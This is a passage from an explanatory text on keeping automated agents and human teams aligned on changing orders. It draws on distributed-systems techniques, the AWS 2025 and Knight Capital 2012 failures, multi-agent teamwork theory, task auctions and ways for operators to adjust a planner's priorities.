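Software engineers have other methods for systems in which some parts may be working from old instructions. One is to give each new order a higher version number. If "south first" is version 7 and "north first" is version 8, a drone that has received version 8 can reject a delayed copy of version 7. This stops the drone from going back to an old order, but it doesn't help a drone that never received version 8.

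A lease is a permission that expires unless somebody renews it. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed leases for computers that keep local copies of shared files, and found that short leases performed well and limited the effect of failures. In the flood, the coordinator could give the drones permission to search the south for 20 minutes at a time. After deciding to move the search north, the coordinator stops renewing that permission. Within 20 minutes, any drone working properly will stop searching the south, even if no message reaches it. The coordinator still can't be sure that the drones have gone north, but knows roughly how long they might keep following the old order.

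Shorter leases remove old orders sooner but require more messages. Twenty drones with 20-minute leases need 60 renewals an hour, while one-minute leases would need 1,200. Someone also has to decide whether each order is still right before renewing it. If a computer had automatically renewed "south first" all afternoon, the drones would have been no more useful.

When several people or computers can issue orders and may lose contact with one another, requiring majority agreement stops them from approving contradictory orders. If five servers hold the current priority and any change needs three votes, two conflicting changes cannot both pass, because any two groups of three share at least one server, which votes only once. If the network splits into groups of three and two, the group of three can still approve changes while the group of two has to wait. Majority agreement settles which order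 is current, but does not ensure that every drone has received it.

Codemia's *Split Brain and Fencing Tokens* (2026) describes how servers that lose contact with their leader may elect a new one while the old one keeps giving orders. Leases, which grant permission for a limited time, don't fully solve this, because a program can pause without detecting that time has passed. In an example from Kleppmann's *How to do distributed locking* (2016), a program gets permission to change a file, then freezes while the computer frees unused memory. Its lease expires during the pause. When the program resumes, it may change the file even though another program may now have permission to do so.

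The remedy is for the recipient to check each command. The file store records the highest version number it has accepted and refuses anything lower. Engineers call this number a fencing token, and the open-source project etcd has a small demonstration of one blocking a program whose lease has expired. The former leader's commands no longer have any effect, even if it hasn't detected that it lost its position.

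### Amazon, 2025: an old plan replaces a new one

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, one of its largest regions, in Northern Virginia, began to fail because an automated system had applied an outdated plan. AWS describes the failure in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

DynamoDB is a database service that many companies and other Amazon cloud services depend on. To connect to it, a computer looks up DynamoDB's numerical address in DNS, the internet's address book. Amazon changes these addresses constantly as it adds machines or as machines fail. A program called the planner writes plans that say which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the enactor, carry out the plans. They work independently in separate locations, so if one fails, the others can continue.

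Before applying a plan, an enactor checked that it was newer than the last one applied. It did not repeat this check as it worked through the list of entries to update. That night, one enactor was unusually slow. The table shows what happened to DynamoDB's main regional entry. The plan numbers are illustrative.

| Delayed enactor | Faster enactor | Plan in force |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that plan 110 is new, then starts work | | 109 |
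| Keeps having to retry | Applies newer plans, up to 145 | 145 |
| Applies plan 110 | Starts deleting plans much older than 145 | 110 |
| | Deletes plan 110 | None |

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, the entry became empty, and nobody could open a new connection to DynamoDB through it. The other enactors should have been able to install a newer plan, but the deletion had left the system unable to accept any further updates, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

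In a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Craig Howard, an Amazon engineer who works on DynamoDB, explained why every attempted update failed. Each update also recorded the previous plan so that staff could go back to it if necessary. With no plan in force, the software had nothing to record and could not handle that case. Each update had to succeed completely or not at all, so the whole update failed.

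The repair was slow partly because the engineers had too much information. Howard said that his team alone received hundreds of alarms. It took 15 minutes to find the one that identified the cause. The plans had long computer-generated identifiers that were hard for tired people to work with, and many of the repair tools relied on the enactors, which had stopped working. Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., and customers could connect again over the next 15 minutes as their computers discarded the empty answers they had stored. Problems in other AWS services lasted until the afternoon.

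Checking the plan's age at the start was reasonable, but the result was out of date by the time the enactor used it. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) reproduces the fault in a mathematical model. The fault could not occur when an enactor received a plan, applied it and cleaned up in one uninterrupted step. It appeared when these were three separate steps, because another enactor could act between them. An enactor should therefore check that its plan is current in the same step that applies it. The clean-up needs a similar check so that it never deletes a plan that is in use, however old that plan is.

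The enactors already made one check in this way. Each update tested whether the enactor still had the exclusive right to change that entry, and failed if it did not. The delayed enactor passed because it had finally obtained that right, even though its plan was old. Adding the plan's version number to the same test would probably have stopped it. Staff who wanted to go back to an earlier plan would then have to reissue it under a new number.

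Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that the failure involved five features meant to make the system more reliable, including the spare enactors and the clean-up. Amazon's engineers built their own mathematical model afterwards and found that changes made to the software after the original design had introduced the fault. Checking the design only at the beginning would therefore not have caught the problem either.

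The outage also exposed a weakness of leases. Another AWS system manages the physical servers that run customers' virtual machines, and it has to renew a lease on each server every few minutes. It needed DynamoDB to do this, so leases expired during the outage. Virtual machines already running kept working, but customers could not start new ones. When DynamoDB came back, the system had so many leases to restore that they timed out before it could finish, and it had to start again. It recovered only after engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. It finished restoring the leases at 5:28 a.m., three hours after DynamoDB came back. An organisation that uses leases should test whether it can renew all of them at once.

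### Knight Capital, 2012: seven servers out of eight

An old plan replaced a new one at Amazon, while at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, a new program never reached one of the servers that needed it. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended trading. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

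The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a programme for small investors on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. The code was for Knight's order router, which splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code replaced a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed, and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

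A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. When the market opened, all eight servers received the same kind of instruction, but "yes" triggered the new programme on seven of them and the older Power Peg code on the eighth.

Power Peg had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. The eighth server therefore did not stop sending orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this on to the router. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, an average of nearly 19,000 per order.

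Knight's staff tried to fix the problem while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Those servers still had Power Peg, and orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so all eight servers now responded to the flag in the same wrong way. Going back to the previous version is often a sensible response when new software fails, but here staff would also have had to stop the flagged orders or disconnect the router.

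The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. Knight also had a warning before the market opened, when its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them. A new flag might have been safer than a reused one, because the old code would not have responded to it by starting Power Peg. Each order could also have carried the version number of the code it needed, so that an outdated server could reject it.

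Knight had made a similar mistake ten months earlier. After a weekend test in October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added a checklist item, but it did not look for ways to detect outdated data elsewhere. After the larger loss, it agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

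The regulator also found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Amazon's engineers switched off their DNS automation in every region before they knew exactly what had gone wrong, and the addresses already in place elsewhere kept working. According to Kazuya's transcript, they had a fix ready by 22 October and installed worldwide by 28 October.

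## How do members of a team commit to a goal and release one another from it?

Version numbers and leases help a machine reject an old order, but somebody first has to notice that the order is out of date. Often the person or program doing the work notices, and the other team members can't act until they are told. Around 1990, researchers in artificial intelligence began to define that member's obligations to the rest of the team. Others later built those obligations into software.

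### A street that nobody needs to search

Suppose the boat commander and the drone planner's operator have agreed to clear Mill Street. The drones hover over the houses and mark the occupied ones, and the boats fetch the people inside. After ten minutes, a fire crew tells the commander that it has already rescued everyone by ladder. The commander sees no reason to stay and takes the boats to the next street.

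The operator sees the boats leave and has to guess why. They may have gone to refuel, or the current may have become too strong. She decides it was the current, keeps the drones over the street and asks the coordinator for a helicopter, which flies to a row of empty houses. The commander was right to stop working towards a goal that someone else had already achieved, but should have told the operator.

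In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) analysed the same situation as Bob and Alice's drive home from the party. They concluded that individual intentions are not enough to make a convoy. Even if both drivers are considerate and neither has dropped the goal, things can go wrong because each knows that the other could drop it privately.

### The joint persistent goal

Their remedy was a stronger kind of commitment called a joint persistent goal. Two members have one towards a result *p*, for a reason *q*, if three conditions hold:

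- They mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
- They mutually believe that both of them want *p* to become true.
- They mutually believe that each has *p* as at least a "weak goal", and this lasts until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that it never can be, or that *q* no longer holds.

Mutual belief has the same endless levels as common knowledge, but it may be false. A member who has *p* as a weak goal either still wants to achieve it, or has privately learned that it is achieved or impossible and wants the team to mutually believe this. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* restates the definition so that a member who learns that *q* no longer holds must report that too.

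In Mill Street, *p* is "everyone is out of the street", and *q* might be "the coordinator ranks the north bank first". Once the fire crew reports that the street is clear, the commander no longer has to clear it but must make sure the operator knows. One radio message and a reply would normally be enough.

Levesque and his colleagues first tried a simpler definition, in which both members keep wanting *p* until they mutually believe that it is achieved or impossible. This fails when one member privately learns that *p* is achieved or impossible. A commander who knows that a street is empty can't keep wanting to empty it, but the definition would require this until the operator knew too. They also rejected letting the commitment lapse whenever mutual belief breaks down, because any doubt about the other member would then end it. They therefore replaced the duty to achieve *p* with a duty to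 report on it.

A member who only suspects that a partner has given up must keep working. This can waste effort, but the partner is committed to saying so if the work is pointless, and a team whose members stopped at the first suspicion would soon break up. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) describe this as an exchange in which members accept some overhead and can in return share the work in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings. The exchange depends on trust, since there is no joint commitment if either party doubts that the other shares the goal. Levesque and colleagues noted that most international treaties rely on verification for this reason.

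The theory does not rank goals. In a footnote, the researchers say it would be better to let an agent drop a goal that conflicts with one of higher priority, and to let priorities change over time. Without such a change, a team can put its ranking into *q*. If the boats and drones had committed to searching the south bank *because the coordinator ranked it first*, the radio call about the north wall would have made that goal irrelevant. The boat commander, who heard the call, would then have had to tell the drone planner's operator.

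### SharedPlans

In *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) thought this duty to report was too rigid. They also wanted to explain how a team works when its plan is unfinished and its members do different jobs. In their main example, Kate and Dan agree to make dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together.

To have what Grosz and Kraus call a SharedPlan, Kate and Dan must mutually believe in a recipe for the whole dinner, which here means the division into three dishes. Each must intend that the dinner get made and that the other succeed with their part. Each dish also needs its own plan. One of them can make the plan for the appetizer or the lasagna alone, but both must share the plan for the dessert.

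Any part of the plan can be incomplete. Kate may have settled on mushroom puffs without choosing a recipe. If she later finds she can't make them, the plan becomes less complete. Dan needs to know that she has a way to make the puffs and can carry it out, but he doesn't need to know the method. They could also pay someone else to make the dessert.

Grosz and Kraus distinguish intending *to* do something from intending *that* it happen. Dan intends that Kate succeed in making her puffs, though he doesn't intend to make them himself, so he has a reason to mention the conflict if both their dishes need the same pan at the same time. Suppose that in the flood, charging the drones' batteries will overload the generator that runs the boats' radio. A drone planner designed to intend that the whole rescue succeed would have a reason to report this, but one designed only to search streets would not.

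If Kate burns the puffs, she still intends that the dinner get made, and she will tell Dan if she thinks telling him will help. If she gives up on the dinner, she will tell him only if she has another reason to, such as wanting to cook with him again. Grosz and Kraus observed that some people would tell their partner and others wouldn't, and that designers could build computer agents to do either.

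The stricter rule is safer for boats and drones that depend on each other, because a machine that leaves without notice does the same damage as the boats did in Mill Street. SharedPlans better explains how members divide the work and why they help one another. Both theories are specifications for designers, and neither paper tested its theory on a working team.

### Helicopters that waited forever

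STEAM, the program whose rule for sending messages did fairly well in the radar simulation, implements joint persistent goals and borrows from SharedPlans. Tambe developed it after repeated failures in simulated military exercises in 1995 and 1996. A separate program flew each helicopter in a company of up to eight. Programmers had written an instruction for each act of coordination they could foresee, such as a scout telling the others that it had finished. This worked for two or three helicopters, but larger teams kept failing in unexpected ways.

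| What went wrong | What STEAM's pilots do |
|---|---|
| The commander broke off a fight and flew home, leaving the company behind | Tell the others before ending a team goal |
| One pilot processed its orders early and set off alone | Wait until every member has confirmed |
| The only scout crashed, and the rest waited indefinitely for its report | Work out that nobody can scout, and return to base |
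| A pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle, but the company still planned a detour around it | Report that there is nothing left to avoid |
| Every helicopter ran out of ammunition, but the company did not realise that its mission was over | Report their own failures, and end the mission when nobody can continue |

To begin a team goal in Tambe's protocol, the leader broadcasts a request and each member confirms in turn. If the replies don't arrive in time, the leader repeats the request. If a member disagrees, the leader's choice stands, because Tambe left negotiation for later work.

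Each pilot keeps its own list of what the team mutually believes, separate from what it has found out for itself. It can end a team goal only by updating this list, which normally means broadcasting the news. If a pilot sees tanks on the route, it tells the others to stop following the route instead of turning aside on its own, and it gives the tanks' position, which they will need to get away.

STEAM also records how a team goal depends on its members. Some goals need everyone, some need only one member, and sometimes one member's job depends on another's, as when a formation depends on its lead helicopter. If an essential member fails, the team takes on the repair as a new joint goal. It looks for a member who has the right abilities and no other essential job, and that member announces the change of role.

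STEAM's general rules save programmers work when a goal changes. Military experts asked for the company to avoid enemy vehicles that it had flown over before. The programmers had to write the evasive manoeuvres, but to coordinate them they only had to add one condition under which the current route became impossible. The general rules then made sure that whoever saw the vehicles told everyone else.

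### Announcing the end or giving a warning

A pilot is sometimes unsure whether what it has seen should end the team's goal. If it raises a false alarm, the others may abandon a good plan. STEAM therefore extends its basic comparison of a mix-up with the burden of a message. A pilot announces the end of a goal if

δ × τ × *C*<sub>mt</sub> > *C*<sub>c</sub> + (1 − δ) × *C*<sub>n</sub>

Here δ is the probability that the event ends the goal, and τ is the probability that the others don't already know about it. *C*<sub>mt</sub> is the loss from a mix-up, *C*<sub>c</sub> is the burden of sending the message and *C*<sub>n</sub> is the harm from a false alarm.

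Suppose the drone planner's operator sees water rising towards the ramp that the boats use, and thinks there is a 30% chance that it will flood. There is a 90% chance that the boat commander doesn't know. A mix-up would lose the team 10, a message loses 0.5 and a false alarm loses 4. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.9 × 10 = 2.7 from staying silent and 0.5 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.3 from announcing that the ramp is out of use, so the operator should not announce it. But STEAM also allows a weaker message, a warning that the goal is under threat, which leaves the others free to carry on. Since a warning does no harm if it is wrong, the operator should send one if it would be nearly as useful as the announcement.

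STEAM approximates this calculation by rating the probabilities as low, medium or high. Its designers have to supply the losses, so the result depends on how bad they judge a mix-up to be.

### What the tests of STEAM found

Tambe compared three teams of four helicopters under six conditions, including poor visibility, shared radio channels and messages that were more burdensome to send. "Balanced" pilots used the full calculation to decide whether to communicate, "cautious" pilots always communicated, and "reckless" pilots communicated only when the loss from a mix-up was high. The balanced team completed its mission under all six conditions, sending fewer messages when they were more burdensome and more when visibility was poor. The cautious team also succeeded every time but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team failed even under normal conditions.

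In another test, with transport helicopters and their escorts, the reckless team did as well as the balanced one while sending only one or two messages. When Tambe made the transports arrive late at the meeting point, the balanced team adapted and the reckless team did not. A team that rarely communicates can therefore look efficient but fail to adapt when its circumstances change.

Always communicating also became impractical as teams grew. With more than six attack helicopters, the computer could no longer simulate the cautious team in real time. That limit came from using a single 1990s workstation, but the proportion of extra messages would still matter to people who had to read them.

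The same 283 rules worked without additions for both the attack and the transport helicopters. In simulated football, Tambe could use only 38% of them, mainly because the players couldn't reliably tell what their teammates were doing, and so couldn't use rules that depend on detecting a teammate's failure.

These results are encouraging, but Tambe built STEAM, chose the test conditions and defined the comparison teams. All the members were programs that followed the same rules, so the tests don't show what happens when one member is a person too busy to confirm.

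### When nobody can be certain

Both theories depend on mutual belief, which messages alone can't establish if any of them might get lost, a difficulty known as the two generals problem. Levesque and colleagues avoided it by assuming that members can always reach mutual belief eventually. Tambe described it as an open issue, although repeating an unanswered request fixed one failure he reported, in which radio interference had wiped out a commander's first message.

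In practice, members can treat mutual belief as something to work towards. Tambe pointed out that the theory requires members to commit to attaining it but doesn't prescribe any particular message. A boat commander who has radioed twice that Mill Street is clear, and then sees the drones leave, has done enough to meet that commitment.

A commitment can also end without any messages. Levesque and his colleagues suggested that the reason *q* could include an expiry date. If the commander and the operator agree to work on Mill Street until four o'clock, their commitment ends at four.

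### Vehicles that bid for tasks

Members can also reduce how much they have to agree on. Drones dividing up a list of tasks could first exchange information until they all have the same view of the situation, and then work out the division. Alternatively, they could hold an auction, in which each drone bids based on its own view and the highest bid wins. *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of such methods, reports that most auctions can divide tasks without conflicts even when the bidders' views differ.

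*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced the consensus-based bundle algorithm, a widely used auction that needs no auctioneer. In the first of its two repeating phases, each vehicle builds a bundle, an ordered list of tasks it is bidding for. It keeps adding the task that raises its total score the most, and bids the amount of the increase. It skips any task for which it has a record of a higher bid.

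In the second phase, the vehicles exchange bids and record the highest one for each task. A vehicle that has lost a task drops it, along with every task it added afterwards, because it based its bids for those later tasks on doing the lost one as well.

Suppose drones A and B can each visit a school on the south bank and a mill on the north bank. The school is worth 10 if A visits it and 9 if B does. The mill is worth 8 if A visits it and 6 if B does. If a drone visits both, the second visit is worth 3 less because the drone's battery is running down.

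| | Drone A bids | Drone B bids | After they exchange bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | School 10, then mill 5 | School 9, then mill 3 | A holds both, and B drops both |
| Round 2 | School 10, then mill 5 | Mill 6 | A keeps the school, and B wins the mill |

B can bid more for the mill in the second round because the mill is now its first task. Neither drone can improve its position after that, so the auction ends with a total of 16. The best possible total is 17, with A at the mill and B at the school.

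Choi and his colleagues proved that the result is always worth at least half of the best possible total, and in simulations it usually exceeded 90%. The worst cases arise when a high bid blocks a better combination. If each drone could visit only one place, and the mill were worth 9 to A and nothing to B, A would still take the school with its bid of 10. The total would be 10, although sending A to the mill and B to the school would be worth 18.

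The guarantee requires that the vehicles can pass messages to one another, at least through other vehicles, and that their scores reflect the tasks' real value. As *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024) explains, a task also mustn't become more valuable to a vehicle because that vehicle has taken on other tasks. This condition would fail if photographs of both ends of a bridge were useful together but useless apart. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) describes adjusting the bids of satellites whose planning software breaks this condition, so that they can still reach agreement.

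The basic algorithm also gives each task to only one vehicle, so it can't ensure that a boat and a drone go to the same street. Later versions can handle tasks that need several vehicles.

### Bids based on different priorities

The drones can agree on every winning bid and still have different priorities. Suppose the coordinator doubles the value of the north bank and halves that of the south. If both drones receive the change, A wins the mill, now worth 16, and B takes the school, now worth 4.5, for a total of 20.5. If only B receives it, A still bids 10 for the school and 5 for the mill, so B wins the mill with a bid of 12. The auction still ends normally, but the result is worth only 5 + 12 = 17 under the new priorities.

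If only A receives the change, the drones still happen to reach the best result. So the coordinator can't tell from a conflict-free division that every drone is using the current priorities. Each bid would also have to include the version number of the priorities it was based on.

Bids must also use the same units. If B's operator entered values out of 100 while A's operator used values out of 10, B would bid 90 for the school and win both tasks, but the total would be only 12 under the original priorities. Organisations that each run their own vehicles would therefore have to agree on what a point is worth before they could hold a useful auction.

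When tasks appear or change during a mission, the vehicles have to bid again, and *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) stresses how much depends on how quickly they reach a new agreement. Lost messages make this harder. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) tested six methods, mostly with four simulated robots and ten places to visit. As communication got worse, a version of the bundle algorithm designed for irregular messages stopped producing stable or usable divisions of the tasks in some conditions.

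Two other methods remained reliable in every condition tested. In one, each robot predicts the plans of some of its teammates. In the other, each robot works out for itself which robot should go to which place. Both need less negotiation than an auction. But no method could prevent duplicate visits entirely, because a robot that didn't receive word that a visit was complete could go to the same place again, as the drones hovering over Mill Street did.

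### Deciding when to ask a person

An agent may also have to hand a choice to a person, as when a drone needs approval to drop a life raft. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, recommend transfer-of-control strategies, which weigh the quality of a person's decision against the delay and disruption of asking for it. A strategy can include several steps. For example, the agent might ask the coordinator, wait for a set time and then decide on its own if no answer comes.

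Suppose the coordinator's decision about the raft is worth 10, the drone's own decision is worth 5, and each minute of waiting subtracts 1. A coordinator who is free has a 50% chance of answering in any minute, while a busy one has a 10% chance.

| What the drone does | Coordinator is free | Coordinator is busy |
|---|---|---|
| Decides at once | 5 | 5 |
| Waits as long as it takes | 8 | 0 |
| Waits up to two minutes, then decides | 7.25 | 4.05 |

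If the coordinator is equally likely to be free or busy, waiting for up to two minutes has the highest average of the three, at 5.65. Waiting indefinitely has the lowest, at 4, even though it is the best choice when the coordinator is free. Waymo's cars had a similar problem during the blackout. A drone that can see how many requests are waiting could do better than it would with any fixed limit by deciding at once when the queue is long.

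A time limit doesn't suit every decision. If the drone's own choice could kill someone, the value of that choice might be far below zero, and the drone should keep waiting or do something reversible, such as hovering nearby with the raft. Mirsky and colleagues describe a personal assistant program that might move a routine appointment by itself but should ask before cancelling an important meeting. They warn that too many approval requests wear people out, and that asking is useless if the person lacks the time, context or expertise to decide.

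They also want systems to record who has promised to do what, so that a failure leads the members to coordinate again. The record should include promises people make to machines. A coordinator who decides to leave the raft to someone else without telling the drone has silently dropped a goal, as the boat commander did in Mill Street.

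## How can a person change the priorities of an automated planner at work?

A short radio call can redirect the boat commander, but the drone planner needs the same change in a form it can calculate with. Many planning programs choose among plans with an objective function, a formula that scores each plan, usually by multiplying its result on each goal by a weight and adding the products. The weights are the planner's priorities. Changing them can be as simple as typing a number, if someone knows which number to type and what the planner will do as a result.

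### The weight at which the plan changes

Suppose the drone planner has two goals, search and tracking. Search means covering streets that no drone has seen yet, and tracking means keeping a camera on people already found until a boat arrives. Plan A sends most of the drones to new streets and scores 8 on search and 2 on tracking. Plan B keeps more drones over occupied roofs and scores 3 on search and 6 on tracking. Each goal has a weight, and the two weights add up to 1.

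| Weight on search | Plan A's score | Plan B's score | The planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.2 | 3.9 | A |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | A |
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 5.1 | B |

If *w* is the weight on search, plan A scores 2 + 6*w* and plan B scores 6 − 3*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 4/9, or about 0.444. Lowering the weight from 0.7 to 0.5 makes search much less important but doesn't change what the drones do, while lowering it from 0.45 to 0.44 makes several of them turn round. Watching the drones is therefore a poor way to tell whether the planner has received a change, so the coordinator also needs to see the weights.

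Some plans never get the highest total score, whatever the weights. Suppose plan C scores 5 on search and 4 on tracking. Neither of the other plans beats it on both goals, and the coordinator might well like it best. But plan A outscores it whenever the weight on search is above 0.4, and plan B outscores it whenever that weight is below 0.5. The coordinator can get plan C only by picking it from a list. *Learning to recover* (2026), which describes software for repairing schedules after a disruption, reports that dispatchers of timber lorries asked for such a list. They wanted to choose among several new schedules, each with a different compromise between keeping to the old schedule and saving money, rather than have the program impose one. That way they could use what they knew about conditions in the forest.

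Planners also have hard constraints, which a plan must meet whatever its score. If a rescue helicopter closes the airspace that plan B needs, the planner will choose plan A even with all the weight on tracking. Someone trying to get plan B by raising that weight won't succeed until they find the constraint.

Designers choose a planner's weights for the mission they expect, and those weights can become outdated as the mission changes. A weight of 0.7 on search makes sense in the morning, when the drones have found nobody. By mid-afternoon, dozens of people may be waiting on roofs, and a planner that still uses that weight will leave them unwatched, even though its calculations are correct.

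### Changing the objective during a mission

An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether operators do better if they can change a planner's priorities as they go (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012, *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*). The 30 participants were mostly students, and only one had military experience. Each supervised four simulated vehicles: two search aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. The vehicles divided up the work with the consensus-based bundle algorithm, an auction in which each vehicle bids for tasks. Operators could add search tasks and accept or reject the planner's schedules, but could not send a particular vehicle anywhere.

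The planner could pursue five goals: covering new ground, carrying out the operator's search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile ones and saving fuel. One group of operators had a planner with a fixed objective. Another could choose one of the five goals at a time, and a third could choose any combination. A chosen goal got a weight of 1 and the rest got 0.05, except that destroying targets got 0 unless the operator chose it. The researchers did not offer a sliding scale, because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value.

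Everyone flew two 20-minute missions. In one the orders stayed the same, and in the other they changed every five minutes, from covering ground to searching two areas, then to tracking, then to destroying hostile targets.

Overall performance did not differ significantly between the groups. Operators with a fixed objective could still influence the plan by adding tasks and asking the planner to fit in ones it had left out, and groups of about ten are too small to reveal a modest gain. Operators with adjustable goals had better situation awareness. Those who could combine goals answered questions about the mission more accurately than those who could choose only one, and both of these groups were better than the fixed-objective group at relabelling unknown targets when new intelligence arrived.

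The extra control did not seem to increase the operators' workload. Operators in all three groups were busy for about the same share of the time, and those who could combine goals answered some messages faster than the fixed group. They also gave themselves the highest ratings for performance and confidence. But they were no more satisfied with the planner's schedules than the other groups, and one of them wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

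The operators who could choose only one goal had a harder time, although they found the most targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when that was the main order. They changed the objective 28.3 times per mission on average, compared with 12.4 for those who could combine goals. Three of them also destroyed a target when their orders forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. If three such mistakes fell at random among 30 operators, all three would land in the same group about 9% of the time, so the mistakes are a reason for caution about the design but don't prove it was at fault.

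It is also unclear whether the operators contributed anything that a better fixed formula could not. Clare and colleagues point out that the operators may have set better weights than the original designers did, or benefited from the reminders of their goals that came with each new order.

They also describe an earlier experiment by Forest and others, in which six people planned drone missions with instructions to hit valuable targets quickly. The version of the planner that didn't let participants change the weights produced the best plans, judged by value and time. Participants still preferred the version that gave them the most control, and said afterwards that they had also considered risk and distance. People who can change a planner's weights can update it to match the organisation's new priorities, but they can just as easily add priorities of their own.

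### Plays, prohibitions and policies

Setting a weight conveys only limited information about what a person wants. People who delegate to one another also set goals, name familiar routines and rule things out. *Delegation Architectures* (Miller, 2005) lists five ways a supervisor could delegate to unmanned vehicles in a similar manner.

| What the supervisor gives | In the flood | What the planner should do |
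|---|---|---|
| A goal | Search every street north of the river by nightfall | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| A plan | Run the "street sweep" routine | Follow it, or report that it can't |
| A prohibition | Don't fly over the hospital's helicopter pad | Avoid it, or report that it can't |
| A requirement | Pass over the school on the way | Include it, or report that it can't |
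| A policy | Someone on a roof matters more than someone in an upstairs room | Get the best overall value |

Miller's Playbook software borrowed the idea of a named "play" from team sports. In a prototype for planning air missions, the user chose "airfield denial" and marked a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. Those five choices could be enough for a complete plan involving several aircraft, because the software already had a template for such a mission, with phases for flying in, attacking and leaving. The user could also specify how the aircraft should fly in and, one level further down, how they should take off. At any level, the user could leave the rest to the planner, which would report problems such as a target beyond the aircraft's range.

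This lets a coordinator give an order in a few words when busy, or control the details when worried. But it works only for situations that the library of plays covers, and Clare and colleagues thought it might be too limited for fast-changing missions. A play can also include steps that are no longer needed. Miller noted that an aircraft already in the air does not need the take-off in its template, and that the software would have to allow for this.

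People write policies for situations that nobody can foresee in detail. In another of Miller's systems, commanders assigned values in advance to different kinds of requests for scarce communications capacity. A request for weather information might have a value of 0.2 in general, but 0.8 if it came from a reconnaissance task and concerned a particular satellite and division. The software would normally check the most specific rules first and apply the first that matched.

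Commanders at several levels can each have a policy and decide how to combine it with the one from the level below. In Miller's illustration, a local commander's policy gives a request a value of 0.9. The next commander up gives it 0.5 and overrides the local value. The top commander gives it 0.7 and averages that with 0.5, so the request ends up at 0.6, a value none of the three chose. A local commander who wonders why a request is so slow would need to see how the software calculated that value.

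A drawback of policies is that a planner with only a policy can always pick the best available plan, even if all the plans are terrible, whereas a planner with an impossible goal has to report failure (last column of the table). If most of the drones lose power, a planner with only a policy will make the best use of the rest, and the coordinator may not realise that half the north bank will go unsearched. Adding a goal with a deadline would produce a warning.

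Miller had built only parts of these systems and had not yet tested rigorously whether they improved people's performance. His list is most useful for checking what a newer planner can and cannot accept.

### Instructions in ordinary language

Language models can now translate a person's words into a planner's settings. The system in *Constraint-Aware Route Recommendation from Natural Language via Hierarchical LLM Agents* (2025) works out from a traveller's request which objectives matter and how much weight to give each. It leaves out scenery if the traveller doesn't care about it, and might give a moderately important objective a weight of 0.5. A conventional search program then finds the routes.

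Dividing the work like this had clear advantages in tests. In *LLMAP* (2025), language models that interpreted the request and left the route planning to a separate program outperformed models that did both. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) reports that models could not reliably find the best solution by reasoning alone but could write the constraints and preferences as code for a solver. Newer models may need less help with planning, but a separate objective function would still let a person read the weights and see how the model had interpreted the request.

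Checking the weights may not be enough, though. In *LAPPI* (2025), a language model fills in other numbers the solver needs, such as how long each visit will take in a sightseeing example. A wrong duration can ruin the plan even if the weights match what the person wanted.

A request can also change things the person never mentioned. *Balancing Act* (2024) studied this in a system for allocating health resources, using instructions such as focusing on young mothers and on those with little education. A formula that favours one group may also shift help among the others. In the study, a language model therefore compared several candidate formulas by how each distributed help, and it could be told to keep unintended shifts small. In the flood, "put families with small children first" might move drones away from streets where many elderly people live alone. The coordinator would want to see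 this change on a map before agreeing to it.

People often discover what they want only when they see a proposal. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, tested planning assistants on assigning each of ten San Francisco schools one of three starting times, which allows 59,049 timetables. The district wanted to spread pupils across the three times, which saves on buses, and to change as few routines as possible. Parents and principals also had wishes about particular schools.

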